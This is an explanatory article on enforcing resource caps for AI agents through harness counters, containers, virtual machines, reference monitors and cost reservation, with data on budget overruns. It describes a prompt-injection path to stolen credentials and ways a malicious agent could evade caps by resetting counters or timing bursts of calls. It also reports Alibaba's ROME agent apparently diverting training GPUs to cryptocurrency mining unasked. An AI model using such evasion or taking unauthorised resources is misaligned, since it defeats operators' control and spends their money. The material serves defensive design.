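# Sandboxes and resource budgets for autonomous agents: what library checks, containers and virtual machines can guarantee

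## Agents, resources and the places where a limit can be enforced

An autonomous agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back until the task ends. People use agents to write software, search the web and analyse data, often leaving them unattended for many minutes. An agent uses processor time, memory, paid model calls and other resources that its operator has to supply or pay for, so the operator usually wants to cap them. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach on a computer, and a budget caps the total amount of a resource that an agent may use over a whole task. Both need an enforcement point, which is a component that can refuse the resource or stop its use. Some enforcement points are inside the agent's own program, and others are in lower layers of the computer.

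### From model to tool call

A language model turns text into more text. It handles the text as tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The harness is the program around the model, and it does everything else. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its coding agent Claude Code as the harness around Claude. "Harness" also has an older meaning in machine learning, which is a test suite that grades a model on set problems. De Macedo (2026) points out in *What makes a harness a harness* that an agent harness, unlike a test suite, acts while the task is still running. De Macedo's definition also requires at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model obeying it. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to spend at most 20 dollars would not meet this requirement.

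Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it over the network to a server that runs the model. The reply contains either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command in this directory". If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, stress that the model can only propose a call, not execute it. Every action therefore passes through ordinary software that can block it before it happens.

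Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates this with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first turn the model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. In the second it requests the contents of two files, and in the third an edit and another test run, which passes. The fourth reply is plain text, and the session ends. A vaguer request can lead to dozens of chained calls.

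The parts of an agent can run on different machines. When a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop, the model usually runs on the provider's servers, while the harness and tools run locally with the developer's rights. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that its user could. Xu and colleagues describe a setup in which OpenAI hosts the model, the loop and the container where the commands run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the harness and the sandbox in separate places. An operator with a suitable graphics processor can also run the model locally, and then the only data that needs to leave the premises is what the tools send out.

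These arrangements determine who can measure what. In the laptop case, the operator can measure a compiler's memory use directly, but the model runs on someone else's computer, so the operator learns about its work from the usage figures returned with each reply. The provider can count every token but cannot observe the compiler.

### What an agent uses up

| Resource | Usual measure | Where it comes from |
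|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Core-seconds (one core busy for one second) | The machine that runs the tools |
| Memory | Gigabytes held at one moment | The machine that runs the tools |
| Disk | Gigabytes stored, or bytes read and written | The machine that runs the tools |
| Processes | Number alive at one moment | The machine that runs the tools |
| Network traffic | Bytes sent and received | The local connection, though the far end may charge for the service |
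| Elapsed time | Minutes on the clock | Passes everywhere, including while the agent waits |
| Tokens | Tokens that the model reads and writes | The model provider, unless the model runs locally |
| Money | Dollars | The operator's accounts with outside services |

The first four are local to the machine that runs the tools. Tokens are normally a purchase, like paid searches, rented servers and anything else the agent buys with the operator's money. The two groups overlap slightly, because an operator who rents the machine also pays for its core-seconds.

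Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured local resource use. They ran Claude Code 144 times on software repair tasks, in containers without resource limits, using one model in the cloud and another on a local graphics processor. Processor use was low, averaging 13.2% of a single core with one model and 7.6% with the other. The harness held about 185 MB of memory, but test suites and package installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two at a time, with peaks of 2–4 GB in the heaviest tasks. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB against an average of 264 MB. The figures cover one harness and one set of tasks, so they are better as a guide to proportions than as a basis for setting limits elsewhere.

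Zheng and colleagues also found that the model's work took 40–45% of the total time. With a cloud model, the local machine has little to do during that time, but the provider's bill keeps rising. An operator who monitored only processor use would miss most of the spending.

Token use grows faster than the number of steps, because each request includes the conversation so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt and the harness resends everything, it has sent 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* calls. After 31 calls, that is 992,000 tokens, although the conversation itself is only 62,000. Bolin concedes that the data sent grows quadratically. Caching reduces the effect by letting the provider reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, and compaction reduces it by replacing a long history with a shorter one.

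### Processes, kernels, containers and two kinds of virtual machine

A process is a running program and its memory. The kernel is the central part of the operating system, which controls the hardware and divides it among processes. A process that needs something beyond its own memory and arithmetic, such as a file, a network connection or a second process, has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Smith and Nair (2005), in *The Architecture of Virtual Machines*, describe how the operating system validates the request and then performs the operation for the program. Pure computation needs no system call, so the kernel also relies on a hardware timer that interrupts running processes at intervals. Without that timer, a program that only added numbers could occupy a processor core forever.

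A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the system, typically with its own files, process list and network settings. It looks like a separate computer from the inside, but all containers on a machine share the host's kernel. On Linux, the kernel measures and caps each group's use of resources through a mechanism called control groups.

A hypervisor works a level deeper. It divides one physical computer, the host, into several simulated computers, each running a complete operating system, the guest, with its own kernel. When a guest performs an operation that touches shared hardware, the hypervisor intercepts it, checks it and carries it out. Smith and Nair consider isolation perhaps the most important use of the technique, because an attacker who takes over one guest does not thereby affect the software in the others. This holds as long as the hypervisor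 has no flaw the attacker can exploit.

Engineers call this simulated computer a virtual machine, but they also use that name for software that runs bytecode, such as the Java virtual machine. A compiler first translates a Java program into bytecode, a set of instructions for an imaginary processor, and the virtual machine then interprets the instructions one at a time or compiles them further. Smith and Nair distinguish the two kinds by what runs inside. A *system* virtual machine supports an operating system and all its processes, while a *process* virtual machine supports a single program and disappears when that program ends. "Hardware virtual machine" and "language virtual machine" are plainer names for the two.

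The two kinds of virtual machine enforce budgets differently. A hypervisor allots cores and memory to a guest as a whole and does not normally track which program inside is using them. A bytecode interpreter handles each instruction of one program, so it can count them and halt the program at an exact number. It counts only the bytecode it executes, so when a coding agent calls an ordinary compiler, which runs as a native program, the interpreter cannot count the compiler's instructions. A language virtual machine is also a process that depends on a kernel for memory and processor time.

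### The path of one command

The test run in Anthropic's example passes several of these components on its way to the processor, and each of them could stop it.

The harness is the first place where a limit can be enforced, because it holds the request before anything has run. It can count turns, add up the reported cost of model calls and set a timeout on a command. Published sources largely agree that this is part of its job. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists budget control among the eleven main aspects of building a harness, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) includes processor, memory, disk and clock limits for each process. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a loop without such controls can cycle indefinitely, run up costs through its tool calls, or start sub-agents until the computing budget is used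 up. A harness may offer these controls without switching them on. In Anthropic's development kit, the caps on turns and dollars both default to no limit.

Once the harness starts the tests, they run as processes, and the kernel controls how much processor time and memory they get. If the tools run inside a hardware virtual machine, the guest's kernel controls each process's share, and the hypervisor caps the guest's total. If the program under test runs on a language virtual machine, its interpreter or compiler can add an instruction count.

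Requests that leave the machine can go through a gateway, a service that all of the agent's outside calls must pass through. Xu and colleagues built something close to this for OpenAI's hosted containers. Their proxy checks every outgoing request against the permitted destinations and only then adds the real credentials, so the container never holds them. A gateway that also tracks spending can refuse the next paid call once the budget is spent.

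Each of these components covers only some of the resources in the table. The kernel does not track spending in dollars, and a gateway cannot measure how much memory a test suite is using. An agent's actions can also bypass a component without any attack. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents, run outside that sandbox and must enforce their own guardrails.

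### Runaway and malicious agents

A runaway agent overspends because of a fault and does not try to defeat its limits. Zheng and colleagues recorded runs that show how easily this can start. They defined a "retry group" as three or more consecutive runs of the same test command, and found at least one in 85% of the runs with the cloud model and 97% of those with the local model. The longest streak was 56 retries. Retries also accumulated unreleased memory, up to 502 MB in the worst case. Much of this may have been sensible work, since programmers also rerun tests after a change. But if the test could never pass, a loop with no cap might continue to the 500th attempt. A simple limit on turns would end the loop without having to establish whether the agent was stuck.

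A malicious agent acts to defeat its limits, whether by its own choice or because an attacker steers it. Anthropic describes such a danger in an early design of its hosted service, where code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the service's access credentials. An attacker could use prompt injection, planting instructions in material the model will read, to make the agent look up those credentials. The attacker could then use the credentials to open new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them. A 20-dollar cap on the original session would not have helped much, because the spending could happen in the new sessions. Anthropic moved the credentials to where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. It presents the case as a design weakness and reports no actual theft.

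### A coding agent with five limits

The running example is a coding agent whose operator allows it 2 processor cores, 4 GB of memory, 60 minutes, 1 million tokens and 20 dollars. The model runs on a provider's servers, and the tools run on a machine the operator controls.

The operator has set no budget for processor time as such, but the other limits imply one:

2 cores × 60 minutes × 60 seconds = 7,200 core-seconds.

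The ceiling of 7,200 core-seconds holds only if both the two-core limit and the one-hour limit are enforced. If nothing stops the agent after an hour and it keeps both cores for another hour, the ceiling becomes 14,400. An ordinary agent would use far less than either amount. At the 13.2% of one core that Zheng and colleagues measured for the cloud model, an hour's work uses about 475 core-seconds, less than 7% of the one-hour allowance. A faulty program that keeps both cores busy for the full hour would use all of it.

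The 4 GB memory limit is tighter. Memory use peaked at 4,060 MB in the same measurements, which is just below the limit if a gigabyte means 1,024 megabytes and just above it if it means 1,000, so a legitimate test suite could hit the limit for a second or two. The 20-dollar limit on the provider's bill covers 1 million tokens at an average price of 20 dollars per million. If tokens are cheaper than that, the agent reaches the token limit first and could still spend the remaining money on other paid services.

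## What it means to guarantee a budget

Of the five limits in the running example, only those on minutes, tokens and dollars are budgets. The 4 GB memory limit is a level limit, which caps how much the agent holds at any one moment. The two-core limit is a rate limit, which caps use per unit of time, because two cores can supply at most two core-seconds per second.

A rate limit bounds the total only for as long as something else bounds the running time. If an agent never exceeds the rate *R*, its total use *U* after time *T* satisfies

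*U*(*T*) ≤ *R* × *T*,

and the right-hand side grows for as long as the agent runs. With two cores, the 7,200 core-seconds of the first hour grow to 172,800 after a day and 1,209,600 after a week. An agent that never stops can therefore use an unlimited number of core-seconds without once exceeding its two cores. A budget has the opposite gap. An agent with 7,200 core-seconds and no rate limit could spend them on 100 cores in 72 seconds, which would stay within the budget and disturb every other program on the machine.

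The same is true of money. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and describes how a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars when nothing caps the total. At 3 cents every two seconds, a loop costs 54 dollars an hour and 1,296 dollars a day, and a rate limit of 30 calls a minute would never interrupt it. The catalogue shows that the failure recurs across independent projects, but not how common it is, because the search covered only overruns.

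### A cap is not a promise of supply

A cap sets the most an agent can take, but the agent may get less. Suppose an operator runs ten agents on an eight-core machine and caps each at two cores. The caps add up to 20 cores, but if all ten agents are busy and the kernel divides the machine equally, each gets 0.8 of a core. An agent with a 60-minute limit then receives 2,880 core-seconds instead of the 7,200 its cap allows, even though every cap has worked correctly.

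"Guaranteeing a budget" here means guaranteeing the maximum an agent can use, which does not ensure that this amount is available. To promise each agent two cores, the operator also has to restrict everyone else, in this case by admitting no more than four such agents to the machine. Similarly, a 20-dollar cap does not ensure that the account holds 20 dollars.

### Four conditions for a hard cap

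A cap is hard if the agent cannot exceed it whatever it does. That requires four things:

- Every use of the resource passes the enforcement point.
- The agent cannot alter the enforcement point or its records.
- The enforcement point charges all use to the right agent.
- The enforcement point can refuse or stop the use in time.

Most of this goes back to work on military computers. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, even if one of them was writing programs to take it over. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The checking mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

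Anderson's monitor controlled access rather than measuring quantities, but its requirements of being tamper-proof and always invoked apply unchanged to budgets. The condition about charging corresponds to his assumption that the system positively identifies all users at all times. If an agent with a 20-dollar cap can open a second account with the same cap, it can spend 40 dollars even when the gateway enforces both caps perfectly.

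Timing matters more for budgets than for Anderson's monitor, which allows or denies each access before it happens. How much of the budget a model call uses may only become clear when the call ends.

The mechanism that enforces a cap must be small enough for someone to verify that the cap is hard. Anderson describes a Honeywell computer on which a hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. The program called the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. The supervisor was therefore part of the security mechanism, and with its supporting software it contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. A resource cap has a similar weakness when an agent can ask a large, privileged program to do work on its behalf.

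Anderson also observed that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, so the existing controls were there to contain accidents and errors. Many limits on agents still serve this purpose. A turn counter in a file that the agent can edit will stop a runaway agent, but a malicious agent can reset the count to zero. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a recent scale that grades sandboxes partly on this point. A sandbox scores 1 out of 4 if the process inside can ignore its enforcement, and 4 if the protected resource is not in the sandbox at all. The piece acknowledges that nearly all the product ratings are based on documentation, not hands-on tests.

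### What an enforcer can achieve by watching a run

Even an enforcement point that meets all four conditions can enforce only certain rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the rules that a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and terminating it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has a record of past steps and can inspect the one the program is about to take, but it has no information about later steps.

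Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A run that breaks such a rule does so at some finite point, and nothing later can repair the violation.

"Use never exceeds *B*" is a rule of this form. Total use only accumulates, so if a run breaks the rule there is a first step at which the total passes *B*, and the total remains above *B* however the run continues. The monitor needs to store just one number, the total so far, *u*. When the program is about to take a step that costs *c*, the monitor applies this test:

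allow the step if *u* + *c* ≤ *B*, then replace *u* with *u* + *c*; otherwise stop the program.

An agent with a 20-dollar budget might buy something for 25 dollars and later get a 10-dollar refund, for a net spend of 15 dollars. The monitor still has to refuse the purchase, because the run might end before the refund arrives.

"The task finishes" is not a safety property. An agent that has failed for an hour might succeed on its next attempt, so no finite record of failure proves that the task will never finish. The monitor never reaches a point where it should intervene, and its only intervention, stopping the run, would prevent the task from finishing. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

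Adding a deadline does not solve the problem. "The task finishes within 60 minutes" is a safety property, because anyone can see at minute 60 that a run has broken it, but a monitor still cannot enforce it. Schneider shows this for a similar rule, that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource, because stopping the program does not stop time from passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count. The 60-minute limit in the running example is enforceable for a related reason. It forbids the agent to act after minute 60 but does not require a result by then.

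Schneider's analysis implies that monitors working side by side enforce all of their rules together, so an operator can have the kernel cap memory while a gateway caps dollars. A monitor does not always have to end the whole run. Basin et al. (2012) describe later models in which the enforcer can also suppress or insert individual actions. For example, a gateway suppresses an action when it refuses one purchase and lets the agent carry on.

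### How far spending can overshoot

The monitor's test, *u* + *c* ≤ *B*, requires knowing a step's cost before the step runs. That cost is often unknown, because the price of a model call depends on how much text the model writes. A simple enforcement point therefore checks whether the recorded total is below *B*, starts the call if it is, and adds the cost when the call ends.

Suppose at most *k* calls can run at once and each costs at most *m*. Consider the last call that the enforcement point lets through. At that moment the recorded total is below *B*, or the check would have failed. The only spending missing from the record is that of the calls now in progress, including the new one. There are at most *k* of them, and together they can add at most *k* × *m*. The final total is therefore

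less than *B* + *k* × *m*.

With a 20-dollar budget and up to ten simultaneous calls costing at most 50 cents each, an agent can spend just under 25 dollars. For example, if the record shows 19.99 dollars spent when ten calls start together, all ten pass the check, and at 50 cents each they bring the total to 24.99 dollars. If the calls ran one at a time, the total would stay below 20.50 dollars.

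The overshoot does not depend on the size of the budget. With a budget of 2 dollars, the same ten calls could take the total to nearly 7 dollars, more than three times the budget. Splitting one large budget among many small tasks can therefore make the overshoot much larger relative to each budget.

Delays in recording costs also increase the possible overshoot, because *k* has to include every call whose cost is not yet recorded, even if the call has ended. Suppose each of the ten calls takes 5 seconds, a new one starts as soon as one ends, and each cost is recorded 60 seconds after the call ends. Each cost is then recorded 65 seconds after its call starts, and in that time each of the ten slots can start 13 calls. There can therefore be 130 unrecorded calls, with a possible overshoot of 65 dollars on a budget of 20. If nothing limits the number of simultaneous calls, the overshoot has no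 upper bound.

The same reasoning applies to processor time. If a program checks an agent's use every 10 seconds and the agent has two cores, the agent can use up to 20 core-seconds between checks, plus whatever it uses while the system is stopping it. Those 20 core-seconds are less than 0.3% of a 7,200 core-second budget. An operator can often ignore an overshoot that small, or set the limit slightly lower to allow for it.

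### Reserving the cost in advance

Reservation removes the overshoot by setting aside the largest possible cost before each call starts. The enforcement point keeps two numbers: *S*, the cost of finished calls, and *R*, the amount set aside for calls in progress. It starts a new call only if

*S* + *R* + *m* ≤ *B*,

and it then adds *m* to *R*. When the call ends, the enforcement point subtracts *m* from *R* and adds the real cost to *S*. If the real cost is never more than *m*, then *S* + *R* never exceeds *B*, and neither does actual spending. Gateways to real model services use versions of this method.

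The guarantee can fail if the check and the addition to *R* are not a single indivisible operation, because ten calls could then all pass the check before any of them has reserved its 50 cents. It can also fail if *m* is too low. If the enforcement point reserves 50 cents per call but a call can cost 80, ten calls can exceed the budget by 10 × $0.30 = $3.

Reservation also sets aside more money than calls usually spend. If calls that could cost 50 cents usually cost 5, ten simultaneous calls reserve 5 dollars but usually spend only 50 cents. The other 4.50 is released when they finish, but until then the enforcement point may have to refuse useful work. Once the agent has spent 18 dollars, only four calls can run at a time, even though ten ordinary ones would cost just 50 cents altogether. At the end, up to 49 cents can remain unspent because it is too little to reserve for another call with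 a 50-cent maximum.

An operator who wants to avoid this bookkeeping can keep the simpler check and lower the threshold. If new calls stop once the record reaches 15 dollars, ten calls in progress can add at most 5 dollars, and the total stays below 20 dollars. This method also depends on correct values for *k* and *m*, and it can leave as much as 5 dollars unspent.

### Limits without prediction

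Both methods need an upper limit on how much of a resource an action will use, and no one can work out such a limit in advance for an arbitrary program. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the proof that no general procedure can decide whether a given program will ever stop. The proof supposes that such a procedure exists and constructs a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program loops forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise, so the prediction is always wrong. A procedure that could state every program's total processor use, including "infinite", would also decide whether each program stops, so it cannot exist either.

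Some programs have an obvious bound, such as a loop that adds up exactly 1,000 numbers. Schneider points out that a program needs no monitor if someone can prove beforehand that it obeys the rule. An agent is a poor candidate for such a proof because it writes new programs as it works, in response to test results and web pages.

The kernel or another program can enforce a cap without the prediction. For a cap of 7,200 core-seconds, it only has to count the core-seconds used and stop the agent at 7,200. The same approach supplies the missing *m* for a reservation. If the harness runs a test suite on two cores and something reliably kills the suite after five minutes, the suite can use at most 600 core-seconds, whatever the code contains. The risk is that this limit kills a suite that needed only ten more seconds.

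### Agents that reason about their budgets

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, argues that the limits operating systems place on processes suit agents badly. One complaint is abrupt termination. Another is that the system typically reacts only after a process has exceeded its limit, when an agent may already have spent a lot of money or done something irreversible.

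Foster wants agents to plan around their budgets. An agent running low could simplify its approach, accept a lower-quality result or ask for more resources. He also calls for "anticipatory" enforcement, in which mechanisms predict an agent's resource use and intervene before the budget runs out.

This would probably help an agent that is trying to do its job. A coding agent that learns it has spent 18 of its 20 dollars could save a working half of the repair and describe what remains, instead of being cut off in the middle of an edit. Prediction could also end a retry loop at 3 dollars instead of 20. Foster sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so the size of these benefits is unknown.

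A malicious agent can ignore the balance it is shown, or invent a reason why it needs more money. A predictor outside the agent is harder to defeat, but it has to extrapolate from past behaviour, and the agent can behave normally until it starts ten expensive calls at once. Suppose a warning system blocks new calls when recorded spending reaches 16 dollars. With the figures used above, the agent can spend 15.99 dollars, start ten calls at once and finish at 20.99. Blocking calls early guarantees a hard cap only if the margin covers the cost of every call that could still be in progress, which here means blocking at 15 dollars.

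Foster recommends enforcing important rules outside the part of the agent that decides what to do, in a smaller trusted mechanism such as a reference monitor or a "budget governor", so that unsafe actions cannot run whatever the agent proposes. Reservation fits this description well because it acts before the money is spent and works equally well if the agent does not know about the budget. The agent can then plan its work to make better use of what the cap allows.

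### Capacity used for the wrong purpose

An agent can also stay within its budget but use it for something the operator never wanted. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME model, describes an apparent case. The developers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well on tasks. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

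The team concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining, although no prompt had asked for this and the tasks did not require it. The account rests on the team's own reading of its logs and omits how much capacity was diverted and for how long. It is good evidence that unauthorised use took place, but weaker evidence about why the model did it, which the developers attribute to a side effect of the training.

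The team had already provided the processors, so the mining could have stayed within a cap on processor time throughout. A cap limits how much processor time an agent uses, and mining uses it just as training does. In the running example, a malicious agent could do an ordinary hour's work with about 475 core-seconds and put the other 6,725 into mining without reaching any limit. A tighter budget would reduce the loss, but it would also stop more legitimate work, because some test suites keep both cores busy. To prevent the mining itself, the operator needs a different rule, such as a list of permitted network destinations. In the ROME case, the first warning came from the firewall.

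### Costs that continue after the agent stops

Stopping an agent normally ends its use of processor time, but not necessarily its spending. Suppose the coding agent rents a server for 2 dollars an hour at minute 59, and the harness stops the agent exactly at its 60-minute limit. If nobody cancels the rental, it costs 1,440 dollars over the next 30 days, which is 72 times the money budget.

Foster raises a related problem: an agent may start child agents that outlive it. If each child begins with a new 20-dollar cap, an agent's ten children can spend 200 dollars on top of what the agent itself spends. Foster suggests that an agent should be able to pass on only part of its own permissions and budget. An agent with 12 dollars left could then give a child 5 and keep 7, and the total would stay at 12 dollars however many children followed.

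A budget guarantee therefore has to cover everything the task starts or buys, including child agents and background processes, until the last of them has stopped costing money. The enforcement point can guarantee the budget for the rented server by reserving its full cost in advance. A rental with no end date has no maximum cost, so the enforcement point has to refuse the request or attach an expiry time that the agent cannot extend. With a five-hour expiry, the reservation is 10 dollars, and the server shuts down on schedule whether or not the agent is still running.

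## Checks inside the agent's own program

A limit in the harness is a library-level check, in which code in the agent's own program or framework decides whether the loop continues. Such a check takes only a few lines of code and needs no special rights on the machine. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compares eight major agent frameworks and reports that all of them offer an iteration cap and a timeout, and seven fully support token limits.

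### Counters, timeouts and cost callbacks

An iteration cap is the simplest check. The harness counts each pass through its loop and stops when the count reaches a limit. This bounds the number of model calls but not their price. In *Token Budgets*, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan ran a task that provokes repeated retries in CrewAI, a Python agent framework, with a cap of five iterations. The task cost 0.43 cents with GPT-4o mini, within his target of 0.54 cents, but 7.5 cents with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 14 times the target.

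An iteration cap also does not limit anything the framework does not count as an iteration. When Khan used a Llama model that sometimes produced malformed tool calls, CrewAI ran out of internal retries and failed in all ten runs before the cap could take effect.

The harness can enforce a timeout by checking the elapsed time between steps and ending the loop if time is up, but this check cannot interrupt a step that is already running. To stop a command that hangs, the harness has to run it as a separate process and kill it if it exceeds a set time.

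A token counter adds up the usage figures that come back with each reply. A cost callback goes one step further. A callback is a function that the framework runs automatically after a certain event, in this case the arrival of a reply. It multiplies the tokens by their prices, adds the result to a running total and raises an error once the total passes the cap. If input costs 3 dollars per million tokens and output costs 15, a call that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 adds

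50,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.18.

The callback runs after the provider has charged for the call, so spending can exceed the cap by the combined cost of all calls in progress at that point. In Khan's tests, a callback of this kind let spending reach between 113% and 168% of the 0.54-cent cap, depending on the provider. Those percentages are high because the cap was so small; an 18-cent call is less than 1% of a 20-dollar budget.

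### Docker Agent's settings

Docker Agent, Docker's program for running agents, puts these checks in its configuration file. The documentation page *Budget* lists three fields: `max_cost` in dollars, `max_tokens` for input and output together, and `max_time` for the time the agents spend working. The operator in the running example would set them to 20 dollars, 1 million tokens and 60 minutes. There is no field for the two-core and 4 GB limits, so they need to be enforced elsewhere.

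All three fields are optional, and a missing one means no limit, so by default an agent has no budget. A misspelt budget name is less dangerous than a missing one, because the program rejects the configuration when it loads the file.

Sub-agents share the budget of the agent that started them, so a run cannot increase its budget by starting more of them. All messages in a session also share one budget, and starting a new session resets it.

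Docker Agent checks its limits between turns, and the documentation advises leaving some headroom because the turn in progress can take the total past the limit. In one of its examples, a run stopped after spending $0.0312 on a $0.0300 budget. A run can exceed its time limit by much more, because the limit does not interrupt a model call or tool that has already started. If a test suite with no timeout of its own hangs just before the limit, the turn never ends and the harness never reaches the next check.

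The money limit also doesn't count calls to a model the program has no price for, as can happen with a private deployment. Docker Agent displays a warning in this case, but an operator who relies on `max_cost` alone has no working cap until they enter a price.

### Sixty-three overruns

Khan's catalogue gives some idea of how such limits fail in practice. He chose 21 open-source projects on GitHub that each had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget, cost or token setting or had a user report of excessive spending. He searched their public issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates and kept 110. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns that users reported, 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget features and 5 are borderline cases.

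The largest single loss in Khan's catalogue was about 2,150 dollars. Another user lost 235 dollars in four days to a fault that made Claude Code compact its conversation in a loop. Its developers fixed the fault within two days of the report. Quick fixes were common, but Khan found no case in which the fix arrived before at least one user had lost money. Ye and Tan cite a press account of a much larger loss, in which two agents in a four-agent system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars.

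Khan searched for reports of overspending, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but can't show how often they happen. He also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget keywords and found relevant reports in 12 of them, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the search terms. But one person classified all of these reports, often from a title and first comment, and the share of projects with reports doesn't measure the share of runs that overspend.

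Khan sorted all 110 cases, including the feature requests, into eight types:

| Type | Cases | Typical fault |
|---|---:|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | The agent repeats a failing action |
| Poor cost reporting | 22 | Usage figures are missing or wrong |
| Growing context | 13 | Each call sends more text than the last |
| Growing storage | 13 | Stored data multiplies |
| No usable budget | 12 | The framework has no overall cap, or a broken one |
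| Delegation | 11 | Several sub-agents overspend together |
| Ignored settings | 6 | The framework silently drops an option meant for the provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | A file adds far more tokens than expected |

The counts are approximate. Many cases fit more than one type, such as a retry loop that continued because the framework ignored the user's retry setting. When a second person sorted the same cases, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, another paragraph of the preprint states that only one person assigned the types. Agreement was much better, with a kappa of 0.84, on whether a report described a bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment.

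### A single agent and a simple counter

The type table suggests that a missing or badly placed check is a common cause, and Khan tested whether a better check would work. He recreated a retry loop from a real bug report, set a cap of 2 cents and ran the loop 30 times with each of five existing tools. Three of the tools limited the number of steps, and two tracked cost but checked it only after each call. With all five, the loop exceeded the cap in every run.

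Khan's library kept spending within the cap in all 30 runs because it reserved the estimated maximum cost before each call. The library is written in the programming language Rust, but a four-line Python counter with the same estimator also stayed within the cap in all 30 of its single-agent runs. The protection therefore came from checking before each call with a high enough estimate. A Python version with a rougher estimate overspent on two of three providers, reaching 168% of the cap on one.

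All 30 of Khan's runs succeeded, but he had set the models to give nearly the same output each time, so the runs were close to one test repeated 30 times. He also ran 160 sessions of his Rust library with varying amounts of randomness and found no overspending there either. All the workloads involved retries, so the results may not carry over to agents that handle images or search large document collections.

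Refusing calls in advance can leave part of the budget unspent. Khan's default estimator reserved about four to six times the actual cost. In a trial with an existing Rust agent framework, a 5-cent cap allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although the agent had spent only 4.04 cents. The cap had to stop some tasks, since the whole set would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents.

### Three sub-agents and one counter

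A counter that works for one agent can fail when several share it. Khan gave three sub-agents a joint budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one call that cost 23 units. In the faulty version, the steps interleaved as follows:

1. The first sub-agent checks the total, finds 0 units spent and starts its call.
2. While it waits for the reply, the program switches to the second sub-agent, which also finds 0 units spent and starts its call.
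3. The third does the same.
4. The three replies arrive, and the program records 3 × 23 = 69 units against a budget of 60.

Programmers call this a race condition. It can happen even on a single processor core, because a Python program can switch tasks while it waits for the network.

The usual fix is a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time use the counter. While holding the lock, a sub-agent checks the total and reserves the number of units it expects the call to use, here 31. It then releases the lock and makes the call. When the second sub-agent checks the total, 31 units are reserved and another 31 would exceed the limit of 60, so the program refuses its call.

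| Version | Budget | Calls allowed, of 3 | Units spent | Runs that overspent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last version used so few units because its prompt was much shorter. The locked Python counter was stricter than necessary, since two calls would have used only 46 units. The Rust version with 60 units refused every call because the estimate was 31 units and each sub-agent's share was 20.

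These near-identical runs demonstrate how the fault works but do not measure how often it occurs. The unlocked version exceeds its budget only when the three calls together need more units than the budget allows. A developer who tested it with a budget of 100 units would see no problem until someone lowered the budget or added sub-agents.

### What the Rust compiler checks

In most programming languages, a program can pass the same object to several functions and keep using it. Rust instead gives each value a single owner. When a program passes a value to another function, ownership moves to that function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the value under its old name. A value can be copied only if its type allows it.

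Khan made the budget a type that cannot be copied. Spending from a budget uses it up and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting a budget uses it up and returns two smaller ones with the same total, which the program can give to different sub-agents. He wrote three Rust versions of the faulty program. One gave the same budget to two sub-agents, another tried to copy it, and the third kept using the original budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three, so a programmer who forgot the rule would get an error message before the agent ran.

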